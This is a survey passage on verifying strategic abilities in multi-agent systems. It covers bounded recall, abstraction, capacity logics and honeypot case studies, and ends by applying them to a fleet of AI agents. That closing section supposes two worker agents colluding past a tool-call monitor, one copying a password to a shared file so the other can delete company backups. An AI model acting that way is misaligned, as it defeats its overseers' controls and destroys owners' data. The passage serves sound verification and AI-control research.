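For nested formulas, the method works from the innermost subformula outwards and swaps the bounds at each negation. Both bounds also apply to agents with perfect recall, because a memoryless strategy still works for an agent that remembers more, and the upper bound assumes perfect information.

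If every coalition in the formula has at most one member, computing the bounds takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. For larger coalitions, the time depends on the size of the largest group of linked states, so the method works best if the members see similar things.

In one experiment, voters choose a candidate and may prove to a coercer how they voted. The coercer then decides whom to punish. The bounds confirmed that the coercer can make sure a given voter either votes for candidate 1 or gets punished. With four voters and 50,625 states, building the model and computing both bounds took 38 seconds. The exact model checker MCMAS took 15 seconds with two voters and 225 states. With three voters and 3,375 states, it had not finished after 48 hours.

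MCMAS did much better on the false claim that a voter can avoid both voting for candidate 1 and being punished, rejecting it in 0.12 seconds for four voters. Exact checking was slow when a strategy existed.

A second experiment models the end of a bridge game. The declarer, who also plays the cards of a partner called the dummy, must win more than half of the remaining tricks against two opponents. Jamroga and colleagues also tested an absent-minded declarer, who sees the cards on the table only at the end of each trick. The times in the table include building the model.

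| Declarer | Cards per hand | States | Time for both bounds | Deals left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 3 | 12,626 | 1 second | 0 of 20 |
| Attentive | 4 | 534,722 | 3.6 minutes | 0 of 20 |
| Attentive | 5 | 2,443,467 | 77 hours | 0 of 1 |
| Absent-minded | 2 | 774 | less than 1 second | 2 of 20 |
| Absent-minded | 3 | 51,865 | 38 seconds | 4 of 20 |

For the attentive declarer, MCMAS took 2.4 hours with two cards per hand and 310 states, and ran out of time with three.

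These results depend on the game. Jamroga and colleagues found by hand that the gap between the bounds grows for decks of more than 20 cards. The method is also of no use for two standard benchmarks, TianJi and Castles, because their states don't record all the relevant moves the coalition has already made. A memoryless agent must then allow for situations that its own strategy would never have produced, so the lower bound misses strategies that work.

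### Adding a third truth value

For bounded recall, Belardinelli and colleagues handle negation with a third truth value. With a memory limit of k observations, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is:

- *true* if A has a joint strategy that ensures ψ;
- *false* if the agents outside A have a joint strategy that ensures ¬ψ;
- *undefined* otherwise.

Both "true" and "false" now depend on some group having a strategy, and a strategy that works with a shorter memory still works with a longer one. An answer of "true" or "false" therefore remains correct for every larger k and for perfect recall, even if the formula contains negated or nested abilities. The algorithm tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it gets one of these two answers.

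In one example, Bob places a blindfolded Alice between two rooms, one containing a toy and the other wrapping paper. The formula is true if Alice can collect both wherever Bob puts her. If k = 1, she has to walk in the same direction each time, so she can't get both. But Bob can't stop her from getting both either, so the formula's value is undefined. If k = 2, she can go forward first and backward the next time, so the formula is true.

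This "false" is stricter than in ordinary ATL, because it requires that the other agents be able to prevent ψ. In the button game without the flag, neither side can guarantee its result, so the formula stays undefined for every k and the algorithm never stops.

In *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone use a related method that changes what the agents observe. It merges states that look alike into one abstract state. The abstract model has perfect information, but it only approximates which transitions are possible. A "must" transition is possible from every merged state, and a "may" transition from at least one.

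If a formula is true or false in the abstract model, it has the same value in the original. If it is undefined, the algorithm looks for a state responsible for the failure, adds detail there and tries again. *An Abstraction-Based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, 2019) illustrates an earlier version on a train and a gate controller with imperfect information and perfect recall.

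### Cutting up the model and monitoring the system

*Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) describes a third approach, which removes states until the relevant agents can tell all the remaining ones apart. The resulting sub-model has perfect information, so a standard algorithm can check it.

One extra state replaces everything removed, and the system stays there once it enters. The method makes two versions of each sub-model:

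- For a lower bound, no fact is true in the extra state. The coalition must achieve its goal without relying on anything that happens there.
- For an upper bound, every fact is true in the extra state. Entering it is as good for the coalition as anything could be.

Negated facts would spoil this, because "not damaged" would be true in a state with no facts. So the method first replaces each negated fact with a new positive one, such as "undamaged".

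If the coalition can reach its goal in the lower version, it can do so in the full model. If it can't in the upper version, it can't in the full model either. The algorithm labels the full model with the abilities it has established. It then tests whether the rest of the formula holds on every run, which proves the formula, or on no run, which refutes it. The number of sub-models can grow exponentially with the number of states.

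If neither test settles the formula, a monitor watches the real system. It reports that a goal is satisfied once every possible continuation satisfies it, and violated once none does. Until then, its verdict is "unknown". *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reactor that should eventually cool down. A monitor can confirm this when the reactor cools, but it can't report a violation while the reactor stays hot, because it might still cool later. If the goal is instead that the reactor always stays cool, a monitor can find a violation but can't confirm success.

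We can learn little about a particular coalition's ability from a monitor's verdict on one run. In an example by Catta and colleagues, a mechanic checks the arm, the mast or the wheels of a Mars rover before a mission, and the goal is to get the arm checked. If the mechanic checks the arm, the monitor reports success, which proves that the rover and the mechanic can achieve the goal together. But the rover can't ensure it alone, because the mechanic could have checked the wheels instead. Similarly, a run on which the goal fails shows that not every run succeeds, but the coalition might have succeeded with a different strategy.

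Catta and colleagues tested the static part of their method, without the monitor, on random models with 10 to 50 states and 2 to 8 agents. They generated 10,000 models for each level of imperfect information. The method gave a definite answer for almost 80% of them. The method took about 10 minutes on a larger version of the rover mission, with dozens of agents and 300 states.

They also compared the three approaches on whether two voters facing a coercer can together avoid punishment. The correct answer is no. The coercer waits several steps before deciding, and longer waits require more memory.

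| Waiting steps | Bounded recall | Abstraction | Sub-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 seconds | 135 seconds | 55 minutes |
| 8 | 7 seconds | 139 seconds | 64 minutes |
| 10 | No answer within 2 hours | 144 seconds | 71 minutes |

For eight waiting steps, bounded recall left the answer undefined with a limit of 7 and settled it with a limit of 9.

The ranking changed on four questions about the small rover model. The sub-model method settled all four in about a second or less. Abstraction settled three, but couldn't decide whether the rover and the mechanic can together get the wheels checked, although they can. Bounded recall settled two with a limit of 1 and ran out of time on all four with a limit of 2. A verifier can run several methods in parallel and use the first definite answer, since any definite answer is reliable.

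### What current tools can handle

In doctoral work on approximate methods, Kurpiewski (2025) describes exact checking under imperfect information and imperfect recall as intractable for many real applications. In 2022, Belardinelli and colleagues extended the tool MCMAS from memoryless agents to bounded recall. Another tool, STV, searches for strategies and verifies strategic abilities. Its 2022 version, *STV+AGR*, adds a web interface and assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the verifier checks one part of a system using assumptions about how the other parts behave, then checks those assumptions separately. This can avoid building one huge model of the whole system.

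Tools can handle much larger models if the agents have perfect information. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first dedicated tool for all of ATL\*. The tool assumes perfect information and perfect recall. For runs that end after a fixed number of steps, it checked a model of a counter with more than three million states in under 1.5 hours. An earlier type of algorithm that lists the states one by one took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states.

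Infinite runs are harder to check, often by several orders of magnitude. On a scheduling problem with infinite runs, six processes and only 257 states, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds, while MCMAS-SL[1G], a version of MCMAS for a fragment of Strategy Logic, took almost 17 hours.

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also used ATL\*AS on a cybersecurity problem in which one attacker targets five servers and two defenders share a budget. Checks of what the attacker can achieve took less than an hour, even with more than a million states. A further check showed that the defenders need a budget of between 10 and 14 units to make sure that a server doesn't remain compromised after ten steps. The amount depends on the rule the defenders use to judge how suspicious a server looks.

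Real defenders would see only what their monitoring reveals. The tool assumes perfect information, so the model imitates this limit by allowing certain actions on a server only if the server looks suspicious enough. But the defenders' strategies can still depend on where the attacker really is. If real defenders must follow the same suspicion rules, the calculated budgets are lower bounds, because defenders who see less may need more. If the rules only imitate limited sight, the model gives the defenders too much information and too few actions, so the real budget could be higher or lower than the calculated one.

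## Logics for agents whose capabilities are unknown

All the methods described so far need a list of the actions each agent can take. A network defender often can't write such a list for an intruder, who may have mastered some exploits and not others. *Capacity ATL* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model of this uncertainty in which each agent secretly has one of several *capacities*, or profiles, that determine which actions it can take. In sport, for instance, right-handed and left-handed opponents can make different moves, and a player who notices which kind they are facing can adapt.

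The 2023 paper defined the models and a logic, CapATL, but gave no model-checking algorithm. Three later papers from the same group added algorithms, probabilities and hidden states. Ballot's doctoral thesis uses these logics to derive strategies for computer systems that adapt to their attackers, according to Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Gabriel Ballot* (2025).

### What a history reveals

Such a model extends a concurrent game structure with a finite list of possible capacities for each agent and the set of actions that each capacity allows. Every agent must have at least one available action in every state, whichever capacity it has. An agent keeps its capacity for the whole game.

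One of the group's examples has three types of attacker. They can all wait, and they know these exploits:

| Profile | Exploits |
|---|---|
| 1 | e₁₂, e₁₃, e₁ |
| 2 | e₁₂, e₂₃ |
| 3 | e₁₃, e₂₃, e₃ |

The digits show which profiles know an exploit, so profiles 1 and 2 know e₁₂.

A *capacity assignment* κ gives each agent one capacity from its list. It is compatible with a history h if it allows every action in h:

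C(h) = {κ : for every agent a, κ(a) allows every action that a takes in h}.

An attacker who has used e₁₂ must have profile 1 or 2. If the attacker also uses e₂₃, only profile 2 remains. Reordering or repeating the exploits doesn't change which profiles remain. As a history gets longer, C(h) can shrink but never grow.

Only the actions an agent takes can rule out a capacity, so an attacker who only waits remains compatible with all three profiles. If a strong capacity allows everything that a weak one allows, other agents can never learn from a weak agent's behaviour that it is weak, because none of its actions rule out the strong capacity. In the example, no profile includes all the exploits of another, so a suitable series of attacks can identify any of the three.

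In *Strategic Reasoning under Capacity-constrained Agents*, Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2024) assume that every agent sees the state and its own actions, but not the actions of others. An agent may still be able to infer another agent's action from the next state. Two histories look the same to agent *a* if they go through the same states and *a* takes the same actions in both.

The formula Kₐ(b ↦ c) means "agent a knows that agent b has capacity c". It is true after a history h if b has capacity c in every assignment that is compatible with some history that looks like h to a. If b's only possible capacities are c₁ and c₂, Kₐ(b ↦ c₁ ∨ b ↦ c₂) is always true, because a knows which capacities are possible, but Kₐ(b ↦ c₁) ∨ Kₐ(b ↦ c₂) is true only if a has found out which one b has. A coalition's goal in CapATL can include such knowledge.

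### Why memory matters again

In ordinary ATL, memory makes no difference if every agent sees the full state. Ballot and colleagues use a small game to show that it does in CapATL. The game, with state names added here, starts in *home*, where agent 1 can move it to *test* or straight to *goal*. In *test*, agent 2 plays α or β. Agent 3 has one of two capacities, one that allows only α there and one that allows only β. If agents 2 and 3 play the same action, the game moves to *goal* and stays there. Otherwise, it returns to *home*.

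Agent 1 wants the game to reach *goal* with agent 2 knowing agent 3's capacity. It can ensure this by choosing *test* on the first visit to *home* and *goal* on the second. Agent 2 knows its own action, so it can infer what agent 3 played from the result of the test. A memoryless agent 1 would have to make the same choice on every visit to *home*. The game may go back and forth between *home* and *test* forever if it always chooses *test*, and agent 2 learns nothing if it always chooses *goal*.

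However, Ballot and colleagues prove that if a coalition can achieve a goal, it can do so with strategies that depend only on the current state and a summary of the past. Each agent summarizes the past by listing the game's steps in order, recording the state, its own action and the next state. It lists the same step at most as many times as there are joint actions that could have produced it. After that, it only notes which states the game visits. In the example, agent 1 lists the step from *test* to *home* at most twice, because there are two ways for agents 2 and 3 to disagree.

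The proof divides a game into phases, each lasting as long as the summary stays the same. Within a phase, the coalition plays an ordinary ATL game with perfect information, in which it has to achieve its goal or reach the next phase. A memoryless strategy is enough for this. Summaries only grow, and there are finitely many of them, so a game has finitely many phases. The coalition's members can't see one another's actions, but they all see the same states and know the joint plan, so each can work out what the others have done.

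The model-checking algorithm builds a model whose states include the summaries, then looks for a memoryless strategy in it. This model can be exponentially larger than the original, so guessing and checking a strategy can take exponential time, which places the problem in NEXPTIME. Ballot and colleagues state this bound for all CapATL formulas, but their argument supports it only for a single ability operator without negation. Checking formulas that negate or nest abilities this way takes several NEXPTIME queries, so the argument gives the bound P^NEXP for them. The paper doesn't prove that the problem is this hard, so there may be a faster algorithm.

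### One secret at the start

Model checking CapATL is therefore decidable with perfect recall, even though agents have private information. CapATL doesn't require public actions, and Ballot and colleagues point out that it also falls outside the known decidable cases with hierarchical information. Copying every state once for each capacity assignment turns a CapATL model into an ordinary model with imperfect information, but this alone doesn't yield an algorithm, because model checking is undecidable for such models in general.

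CapATL differs from the Turing machine game in when agents receive private information. In that game, coalition members can keep receiving new private signals for as long as agent 3 extends the tape. In CapATL, each agent has one piece of private information, which comes from a finite list and never changes. All later information from outside is a sequence of states that every agent sees.

With ten agents and three possible capacities each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 capacity assignments at the start. Each agent's list of possible capacities can shrink at most twice before only one is left, so C(h) can change at most 20 times, however long the game lasts. If agents secretly drew new capacities in every round, this argument would fail, because a capacity could become possible again after the evidence had ruled it out.

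In the 2024 version of CapATL, agents may choose new capacities at each nested ability operator, and they forget what they have learned. An attacker who has revealed that it has profile 2 could then switch to profile 1 and use that profile's exploits. In the 2023 version, agents had to keep their capacities, which Ballot and colleagues expected to make model checking harder.

### A honeypot that identifies its attacker

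The three attacker profiles come from a case study about a honeypot, a decoy system that lets attackers in so that defenders can study them. The defender also has two capacities, "real system" and "honeypot", and the attacker doesn't know which one it faces.

The honeypot has two virtual machines. An attacker can break into machine 1 with e₁₂ or e₂₃, and the defender can see which exploit it used. Machine 2 contains a file of fake passwords and can run one of two services, which are vulnerable to different exploits:

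| Exploit | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| e₁₂ | may succeed, depending on chance | no effect |
| e₁₃ | succeeds | may succeed, depending on chance |
| e₂₃ | no effect | succeeds |
| e₁ | takes over the honeypot | no effect |
| e₃ | no effect | takes over the honeypot |

The defender wants the attacker to reach the fake passwords without taking over the honeypot. By then, the defender should know the attacker's profile, and the attacker should still think the system might be real.

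Ballot and colleagues show that the defender has a strategy for this. The defender first connects machine 1. If the attacker uses e₁₂, it must have profile 1 or 2. The defender then disconnects machine 1 and connects machine 2 with service 2, which only profile 3 could use to take over the honeypot. An attacker with profile 2 gets in directly with e₂₃, while one with profile 1 must rely on e₁₃ and chance. These attacks lead to different states, so the defender can tell the two profiles apart. If the attacker instead uses e₂₃ on machine 1, the defender chooses service 1 and can distinguish profile 2 from profile 3 in the same way.

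When an exploit depends on chance, the honeypot always responds as if it had worked. This doesn't reveal the honeypot, because the exploit sometimes works on a real system too.

The strategy needs memory, because the choice of service depends on what happened on machine 1. The goal requires the attacker to reach the passwords, so the formula can be true only in a model where the attacker can't wait forever.

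### Capacities with known probabilities

A defender may be unable to guarantee success against every profile but still do well against most of them. *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2025) introduced ATL-SA, a logic for this situation. Each agent receives a random capacity at the start, with probabilities that the modeller provides. All agents see all actions, but the capacities are private.

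The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥p ψ means that the agents in A have a joint strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least p, whatever the other agents do. The other agents' strategies may depend on everyone's capacities, including those of A's members.

In the paper's example, two agents arm-wrestle. Agent 1 is right-handed with probability 0.8 and left-handed with probability 0.2. Agent 2 has four possible capacities:

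| Agent 2 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Right-handed, brave | 0.75 |
| Left-handed, brave | 0.15 |
| Right-handed, cowardly | 0.08 |
| Left-handed, cowardly | 0.02 |

Agent 1 can try to intimidate agent 2, who gives up if cowardly. Agent 1 also decides which arm they wrestle with, and wins if its strong arm meets a weak one. A good strategy is to intimidate first and, if that fails, to wrestle with the strong arm. This fails only if agent 2 is brave and has the same strong arm as agent 1. The probability of winning is therefore

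1 − 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 1 − 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.37.

So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩≥0.37 ◇*win* is true. The 0.37 is an average over agent 1's own capacities. A left-handed agent 1 wins with probability 0.85, but a right-handed one wins with probability 0.25. Without the intimidation, the overall probability would be about 0.30.

In CapATL, a coalition chooses its capacities, so it has an ability if some choice works, whereas in ATL-SA it has to play with the capacities it gets. Setting p = 1 therefore doesn't turn ATL-SA into CapATL, because the coalition would have to succeed with every capacity it might receive.

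Model checking a formula with one ability operator is NEXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can guess a set of capacity assignments whose total probability is at least p, then check whether one joint strategy succeeds for all of them. This second step is ordinary ATL model checking on a model whose states also record which capacities each agent may still have. Both the guessed set and this model can be exponentially large.

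To prove this hardness, Ballot and colleagues use a puzzle in which coloured tiles must cover a square grid with matching colours on touching edges. The grid can have 2ⁿ rows and columns, so a solution can be exponentially long. In the game built from the puzzle, the hidden capacities of 2n agents encode a grid position, one binary digit each. Another agent's hidden capacity is one of l equally likely tile types. The opponents name a position, and the player must say which tiles lie there and on two neighbouring squares. The player loses if the hidden position is one of these three squares and the hidden tile differs from the player's answer for that square. For each hidden position, the player can be right about at most one tile type, so it wins with probability at most 1/l. It can reach 1/l exactly when the puzzle has a solution, which gives it consistent answers.

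For formulas with nested abilities, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard and in P^NEXP. These results hold whether or not the members of a coalition tell one another their capacities.

The problem becomes PTIME-complete if the number of capacity assignments grows at most logarithmically with the number of transitions. This is a strong restriction. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, while there are 59,049 ways to assign capacities to ten agents if each has three possible capacities.

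In ATL-SA, random choices occur only when the capacities are assigned, whereas other probabilistic versions of ATL allow them in every round. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that model checking probabilistic ATL is undecidable if agents act on observations and their strategies can use unlimited memory.

Security engineers could use ATL-SA to check whether they can prevent serious break-ins with at least 98% probability, assuming that 90% of attackers are novices who know only three exploits. The answer depends on the 90% estimate being right. ATL-SA also assumes that the capacities of different agents are independent. Under this assumption, if two agents each have a 10% chance of having a dangerous capacity, there is a 1% chance that both have it. If they are copies of the same program, the true figure may be 10%.

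### When agents can't see the full state

*Strategic Reasoning with Capacity-Constrained Agents and Imperfect Information*, by Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, combines secret capacities with hidden states and actions in a logic called CapATEL. With perfect recall and three or more agents, model checking is undecidable, even if each agent has only one possible capacity. In that case no capacity is secret, and the models include all ordinary games with imperfect information. Agents can again keep receiving private information through the hidden states.

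Bounded recall makes the problem decidable, but an agent that remembered only the last k rounds could lose important evidence, such as a revealing exploit that an attacker used long ago. In CapATEL, agents with bounded recall therefore also track which capacities the whole history leaves possible. This adds only finite memory, because the order and number of past actions don't matter. If the number of agents, the number of capacities and k are all fixed, model checking is Δ2P-complete, as it is for memoryless agents in ordinary ATL. If they are part of the input, the paper gives an upper bound of P^NEXP.

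The numbers behind the word "fixed" can be large. An agent with three possible capacities has 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty sets of capacities that the evidence may leave open. An agent's actions reveal nothing about the capacities of other agents, so any combination of these sets may occur. Ten such agents can therefore produce up to

7¹⁰ = 282,475,249

states of knowledge, and the algorithm may have to combine each of them with every possible sequence of the last k states. The actual number depends on how the capacities overlap. If every action either belongs to all three capacities or identifies one of them, only four sets per agent can occur, and the total falls to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

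In one example, a defender can switch a web server between two programs, Apache and Nginx. An attacker can open a user session by breaking into the Nginx version. From there it can try to take full control, but it knows only one exploit for doing so, either for Apache or for Nginx. The defender can't see the attacker's actions, but sensors show whether the attacker has full control.

Ballot and colleagues show that the defender in this example can prevent the attacker from getting full control, except when the defender knows that the attacker has the Apache exploit. The defender switches to Apache at once and stays there. An attacker who knows only the Nginx exploit then never gets full control. One who knows the Apache exploit can get it, but the defender learns of this capacity only after the attack has succeeded.

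### Capacities that agents settle during play

In CapATL, the members of a coalition fix their capacities before the game starts. Ballot and colleagues call this the *static* version and compare it with a *dynamic* one, in which agents settle their capacities as they act. In the dynamic version, an agent that has used only actions shared by several of its capacities can still continue with any of them.

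For example, a client may ask a server in an electricity network for either a safety report or a performance report. For a safety report, the server must update a protected log, which requires a high-integrity capacity. For a performance report, it must read recent, unverified data, which requires a low-integrity capacity. In the dynamic version, the server can wait for the request and then commit to the right capacity. In the static version, it must commit before the request arrives, so it can't guarantee the right report.

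The dynamic version doesn't suit every situation. In another arm-wrestling game, agent 2 offers its strong hand for a handshake, and agent 1 then picks the arm for the match. In the static version, agent 1 can't guarantee a win because both agents may have the same strong arm. In the dynamic version, agent 1 can become left-handed or right-handed after the handshake and win. Ballot and colleagues call this result counterintuitive.

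If a coalition has an ability in the static version, it also has it in the dynamic version. The dynamic version therefore gives an upper bound on what a suspect group can force, whichever version fits the group. The paper states that every formula true in the static version is also true in the dynamic one, but its arm-wrestling example contradicts this, because "Agent 1 cannot guarantee a win" is true only in the static version.

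The two versions have the same complexity bounds. They also treat a coalition's opponents the same way, because in both, every path the coalition must allow for has to be consistent with some fixed capacity for each opponent.

### Gaining and losing actions

An agent can also gain an action, for example when someone installs new software on a robot. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends ATL with operators for such changes. In this logic, ATL-D, the formula [φ : α → A]⁺ψ means that ψ is true after the agents in A gain action α in every state where φ holds. A similar operator removes actions. If a removal would leave an agent with no action in some state, the agent keeps all its actions there.

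In one example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three places: the salon, a balcony and Bob's room. Robot 1 can move left and right, but robot 2 can only move left, and the tank moves only if both go the same way. From the salon, they can reach Bob's room by going left twice, but this takes the tank across the balcony, which is too warm for it. If robot 2 gains the action "right", they can reach Bob's room in one step by going right. If robot 1 also loses the action "left" everywhere except in Bob's room, the robots can't take the tank to the balcony before they have been to Bob's room.

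Model checking ATL-D is P-complete, so these operators don't make model checking harder than it is for ordinary ATL. It is NP-complete to decide whether some series of changes, up to a given size, would make a formula true.

A second logic, ATEL-D, adds hidden states and memoryless agents, and its model-checking problem is Δ2P-complete. In this logic, changing an agent's actions can also give it information. Suppose robot 1 can't tell the salon from the balcony, and robot 2 can't tell the salon from Bob's room. If robot 2 gains the action "right" everywhere, the robots still can't be sure of reaching Bob in one step, because robot 1 doesn't know which way to go. If robot 2 gains it only in the salon, and both robots learn of this condition, they also learn whether they are in the salon and can choose the correct direction.

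A formula in these logics can place a change in the middle of a game, but the agents can't cause the change through their own moves. Galimullin and colleagues suggest allowing this as future work. Their logics also lack the secret profiles found in the capacity logics, which have no way to add an action to a profile.

### The list must be complete

All these logics rely on a complete, finite list of possible capacities or actions. In CapATL, ATL-SA and CapATEL, the modeller must list every capacity an agent might have and every action each capacity allows. Galimullin and colleagues assume a finite list of actions that includes those no agent has yet, and leave brand-new actions to future work. Such a list may be hard to write for an AI agent, because people learn its capabilities only through tests and use.

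If the agent's real profile is missing from the list, the guarantees can fail. Suppose a fourth type of attacker knows e₁₂, e₂₃ and e₃. It breaks into machine 1 of the honeypot with e₁₂, so the defender concludes that it has profile 1 or 2 and switches to service 2. The attacker can then take over the honeypot with e₃. No listed profile knows both e₁₂ and e₃, so the defender learns too late that the list was wrong. If the attacker uses e₂₃ instead, the defender identifies it as profile 2, and nothing in the history shows that this is a mistake.

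## Whether a fleet of AI agents meets the decidable conditions

Even with a complete list of what each agent can do, a verifier may be unable to decide what a group of them can bring about. Whether the verifier can decide this depends on the number of agents and on how the fleet's developer has set up their information and memory.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a documentation page from late 2026, describes a fleet that can serve as a test case. A lead agent takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to subagents. All agents in a session share one sandbox (an isolated computer) and its files. Each agent has its own conversation history and may have its own tools. In one example, a subagent called the researcher can use GitHub, but the lead can't.

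The session also has a log, which records when each worker starts, finishes, and asks for permission to use a tool, according to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*. The rest of a worker's activity appears only in a separate record for that worker. Some files can outlast the session. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes *memory stores*, folders of text documents that agents in later sessions can read and, with permission, change.

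Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a task for this kind of fleet, in which the lead investigates a problem while workers search sources such as error logs and support tickets. Suppose the worker *logs* reads the error logs and finds out which server holds the company's backups. The worker *tickets* reads the support tickets, one of which contains the server's password. A program, *monitor*, approves or refuses every tool call. The harm to avoid is the deletion of the backups.

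### One monitor or several workers

A verifier can ask three different questions about this fleet:

- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬*deleted*: the backups survive whatever the agents do.
- ⟨⟨*monitor*⟩⟩□¬*deleted*: the monitor can keep the backups safe.
- ⟨⟨{*logs*, *tickets*}⟩⟩◇*deleted*: the two workers can together make sure that the backups disappear.

Given a finite model, an algorithm can decide the first two questions, because the first involves no strategies and the second has a coalition of one. The second remains decidable even if the workers remember everything and conspire against the monitor, because only the monitor's observations count. The monitor could keep the backups safe by refusing every call, so a useful specification would also require it to let harmless calls through, and the coalition would still have only one member.

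The third question belongs to the undecidable class because each worker sees something the other doesn't. In ATL, a coalition's strategy must also succeed whatever everyone outside the coalition does. Because the monitor in the model may refuse every call, the formula is false even if the real monitor would approve the deletion. To find out what the workers can do against the real monitor, the verifier has to write the monitor's rules into the model and leave the monitor no choice of action.

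If the rules approve any call with the right password, *tickets* can copy the password into a shared file, and *logs* can read it and delete the backups. A level-by-level search would find this plan after a few moves. With stricter rules, the search might find nothing, but that wouldn't rule out a longer plan.

Splitting a monitor's job between two monitors can make a decidable question undecidable. Suppose one monitor sees only the calls to GitHub and the other sees only the changes to files. Whether they can keep the backups safe is now a question about a coalition in which each member has information the other lacks. It becomes decidable again if one monitor also sees everything the other sees.

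### Who sees which tool results

If the lead saw everything, some coalitions would be ordered. The lead and *logs* would form a hierarchy, with the lead on top. Adding *tickets* would break the hierarchy even though the lead sees everything, because every two members must be comparable and neither worker would know everything the other knows.

In Anthropic's design, the lead doesn't see everything the workers see, because each worker chooses what to put in its report. Even the lead and the researcher can't be ordered by what they observe, since the researcher sees results from GitHub and the lead sees the user's messages and the other workers' reports.

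The shared files don't create a hierarchy either. *Tickets* could record every ticket in notes that *logs* could read, but the hierarchy has to hold after every possible history, including those in which *tickets* writes nothing. To guarantee this, the developer would need software that automatically copies each tool result to the other agents.

If the software gave both workers every log entry and every ticket, the system could be A-cast for this pair, and the workers could still send each other private messages. Alternatively, the software could copy every agent's full history to all the others at fixed intervals, which would satisfy the recurring condition. That condition is enough for unnested formulas whose goals all members can observe.

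Either change would undo part of the design. Anthropic gives each agent an isolated context because this helps improve output quality. Copying could also give an agent more text than it can read. If 25 workers each produced 200,000 tokens (word fragments), an agent that received all of their text would have to read five million tokens.

The supervisor semantics of Dima and colleagues is closer to how the fleet works, with the lead as the supervisor. The match is inexact because reports are selective and arrive late. Still, a supervisor that received full reports immediately could carry out any joint strategy that the workers could carry out separately. So if the workers can't delete the backups with such a supervisor, they can't delete them without one. The supervisor model therefore gives a decidable upper bound on what the workers can do, and this bound is tighter than the one from a model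 in which they see the full state.

In a second Anthropic design, described in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the agents depend less on a lead. Teammates share a task list and write to one another directly, with each message going to a single recipient. The user can also message any teammate without going through the lead. This creates an information fork, because two teammates can receive different private instructions from outside at any time.

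In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) also consider the undecidable version of ATL the realistic one for agents built on large language models (LLMs), but on the grounds that such agents don't observe each other's internal reasoning. The private tool results make the problem hard, though, and hidden reasoning alone isn't enough to cause undecidability. In ATL, a strategy includes the calculation that leads from observations to an action, and the semantics assumes that the coalition has settled on a joint strategy. If both workers saw the same tool results, each could work out what the other would do under that strategy.

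### A log that everyone reads

The public-actions condition requires every agent to see every action as it happens. The session log of May 2026 does not meet this condition because it omits most of the workers' actions. Developers can look up the rest in separate records, but the workers don't see those records.

Suppose Anthropic sent every agent a complete list of tool calls. *Logs* would then see that *tickets* had opened ticket 12, but not what the ticket contained. The customer who wrote it is also an agent in the model, and their choice of words would still be hidden. To meet the condition, the list would also have to include the result of each call. The condition would still allow agents to have private information at the start, such as different instructions for each worker.

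Timing is another obstacle. All the decidable cases with perfect recall assume that agents move in rounds and can count them. The workers in this fleet run in parallel, each at its own pace. While *logs* waits for a slow search, it can't tell whether *tickets* has made two calls or twenty. A developer could make the agents wait for one another after every call, but the fleet would lose much of the speed it gains from working in parallel.

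*Dynamic workflows* move slightly in this direction. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes them as scripts, written by the AI model Claude, that run many subagents. A workflow proceeds in phases and combines the agents' results. The phases could serve as rounds in a coarse model, but such a model would omit everything that happens within a phase.

### Context windows, files and budgets

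An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system whose lead agent saves its plan to memory because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens. An LLM agent that saves no such notes has bounded recall, so model checking is decidable in principle.

In practice, the bound is far too large to use. If each token is one of 100,000 possible ones, there are

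100,000^200,000 = 10^1,000,000

ways to fill the window. A memoryless strategy would need a table with one row for each of them. The algorithms that enumerate or guess such tables work for agents with a few dozen observations.

Persistent files extend the memory further. A session can have up to eight memory stores, with up to 10,000 documents each. Even if each document held only a yes or no, they could have 2^80,000 possible combinations of contents, a number with 24,083 digits. Later sessions can use new stores, and a worker with access to GitHub could leave notes there. The fleet's memory is finite at any moment, but no limit holds over its lifetime, and the decidable case needs a limit fixed in advance.

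A verifier can replace the text with a few facts, such as whether *logs* has the password. This makes the model small, but if the facts omit something a worker could remember and use, the model gives only a lower bound on what the worker can do.

Developers can set a spending limit when they create an Anthropic session. Every call to the model costs money, so the limit also bounds how many moves the agents can make. This makes the question decidable, although a long session still allows far too many strategies to search exhaustively. The bound also covers only one session, and the memory stores connect each session to later ones.

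### When the number of agents isn't fixed

A concurrent game structure has a fixed set of agents. The fleet meets this condition if the lead only delegates to subagents, because a session can have at most 25 at a time. The structure can include 25 places for subagents and leave some idle. But agents in a dynamic workflow don't count towards this limit, and Anthropic's agent teams have no hard limit, although Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates.

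A verifier can't write out every state of a very large fleet. A fleet of 10,000 agents, each with only two possible states, would have 2^10,000 joint states, a number with 3,011 digits.

*Parameterised verification* checks whether a property holds for every possible number of agents. The modeller describes one or a few types of agent, and the system may contain any number of copies of each. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Kouvaros and Lomuscio point out that this problem is undecidable in general. For a certain class of systems, they prove that there is a *cutoff*, a number of agents large enough to represent every larger system. A verifier can then check one finite system of that size. They implemented the method as an extension of MCMAS and illustrated it with robots.

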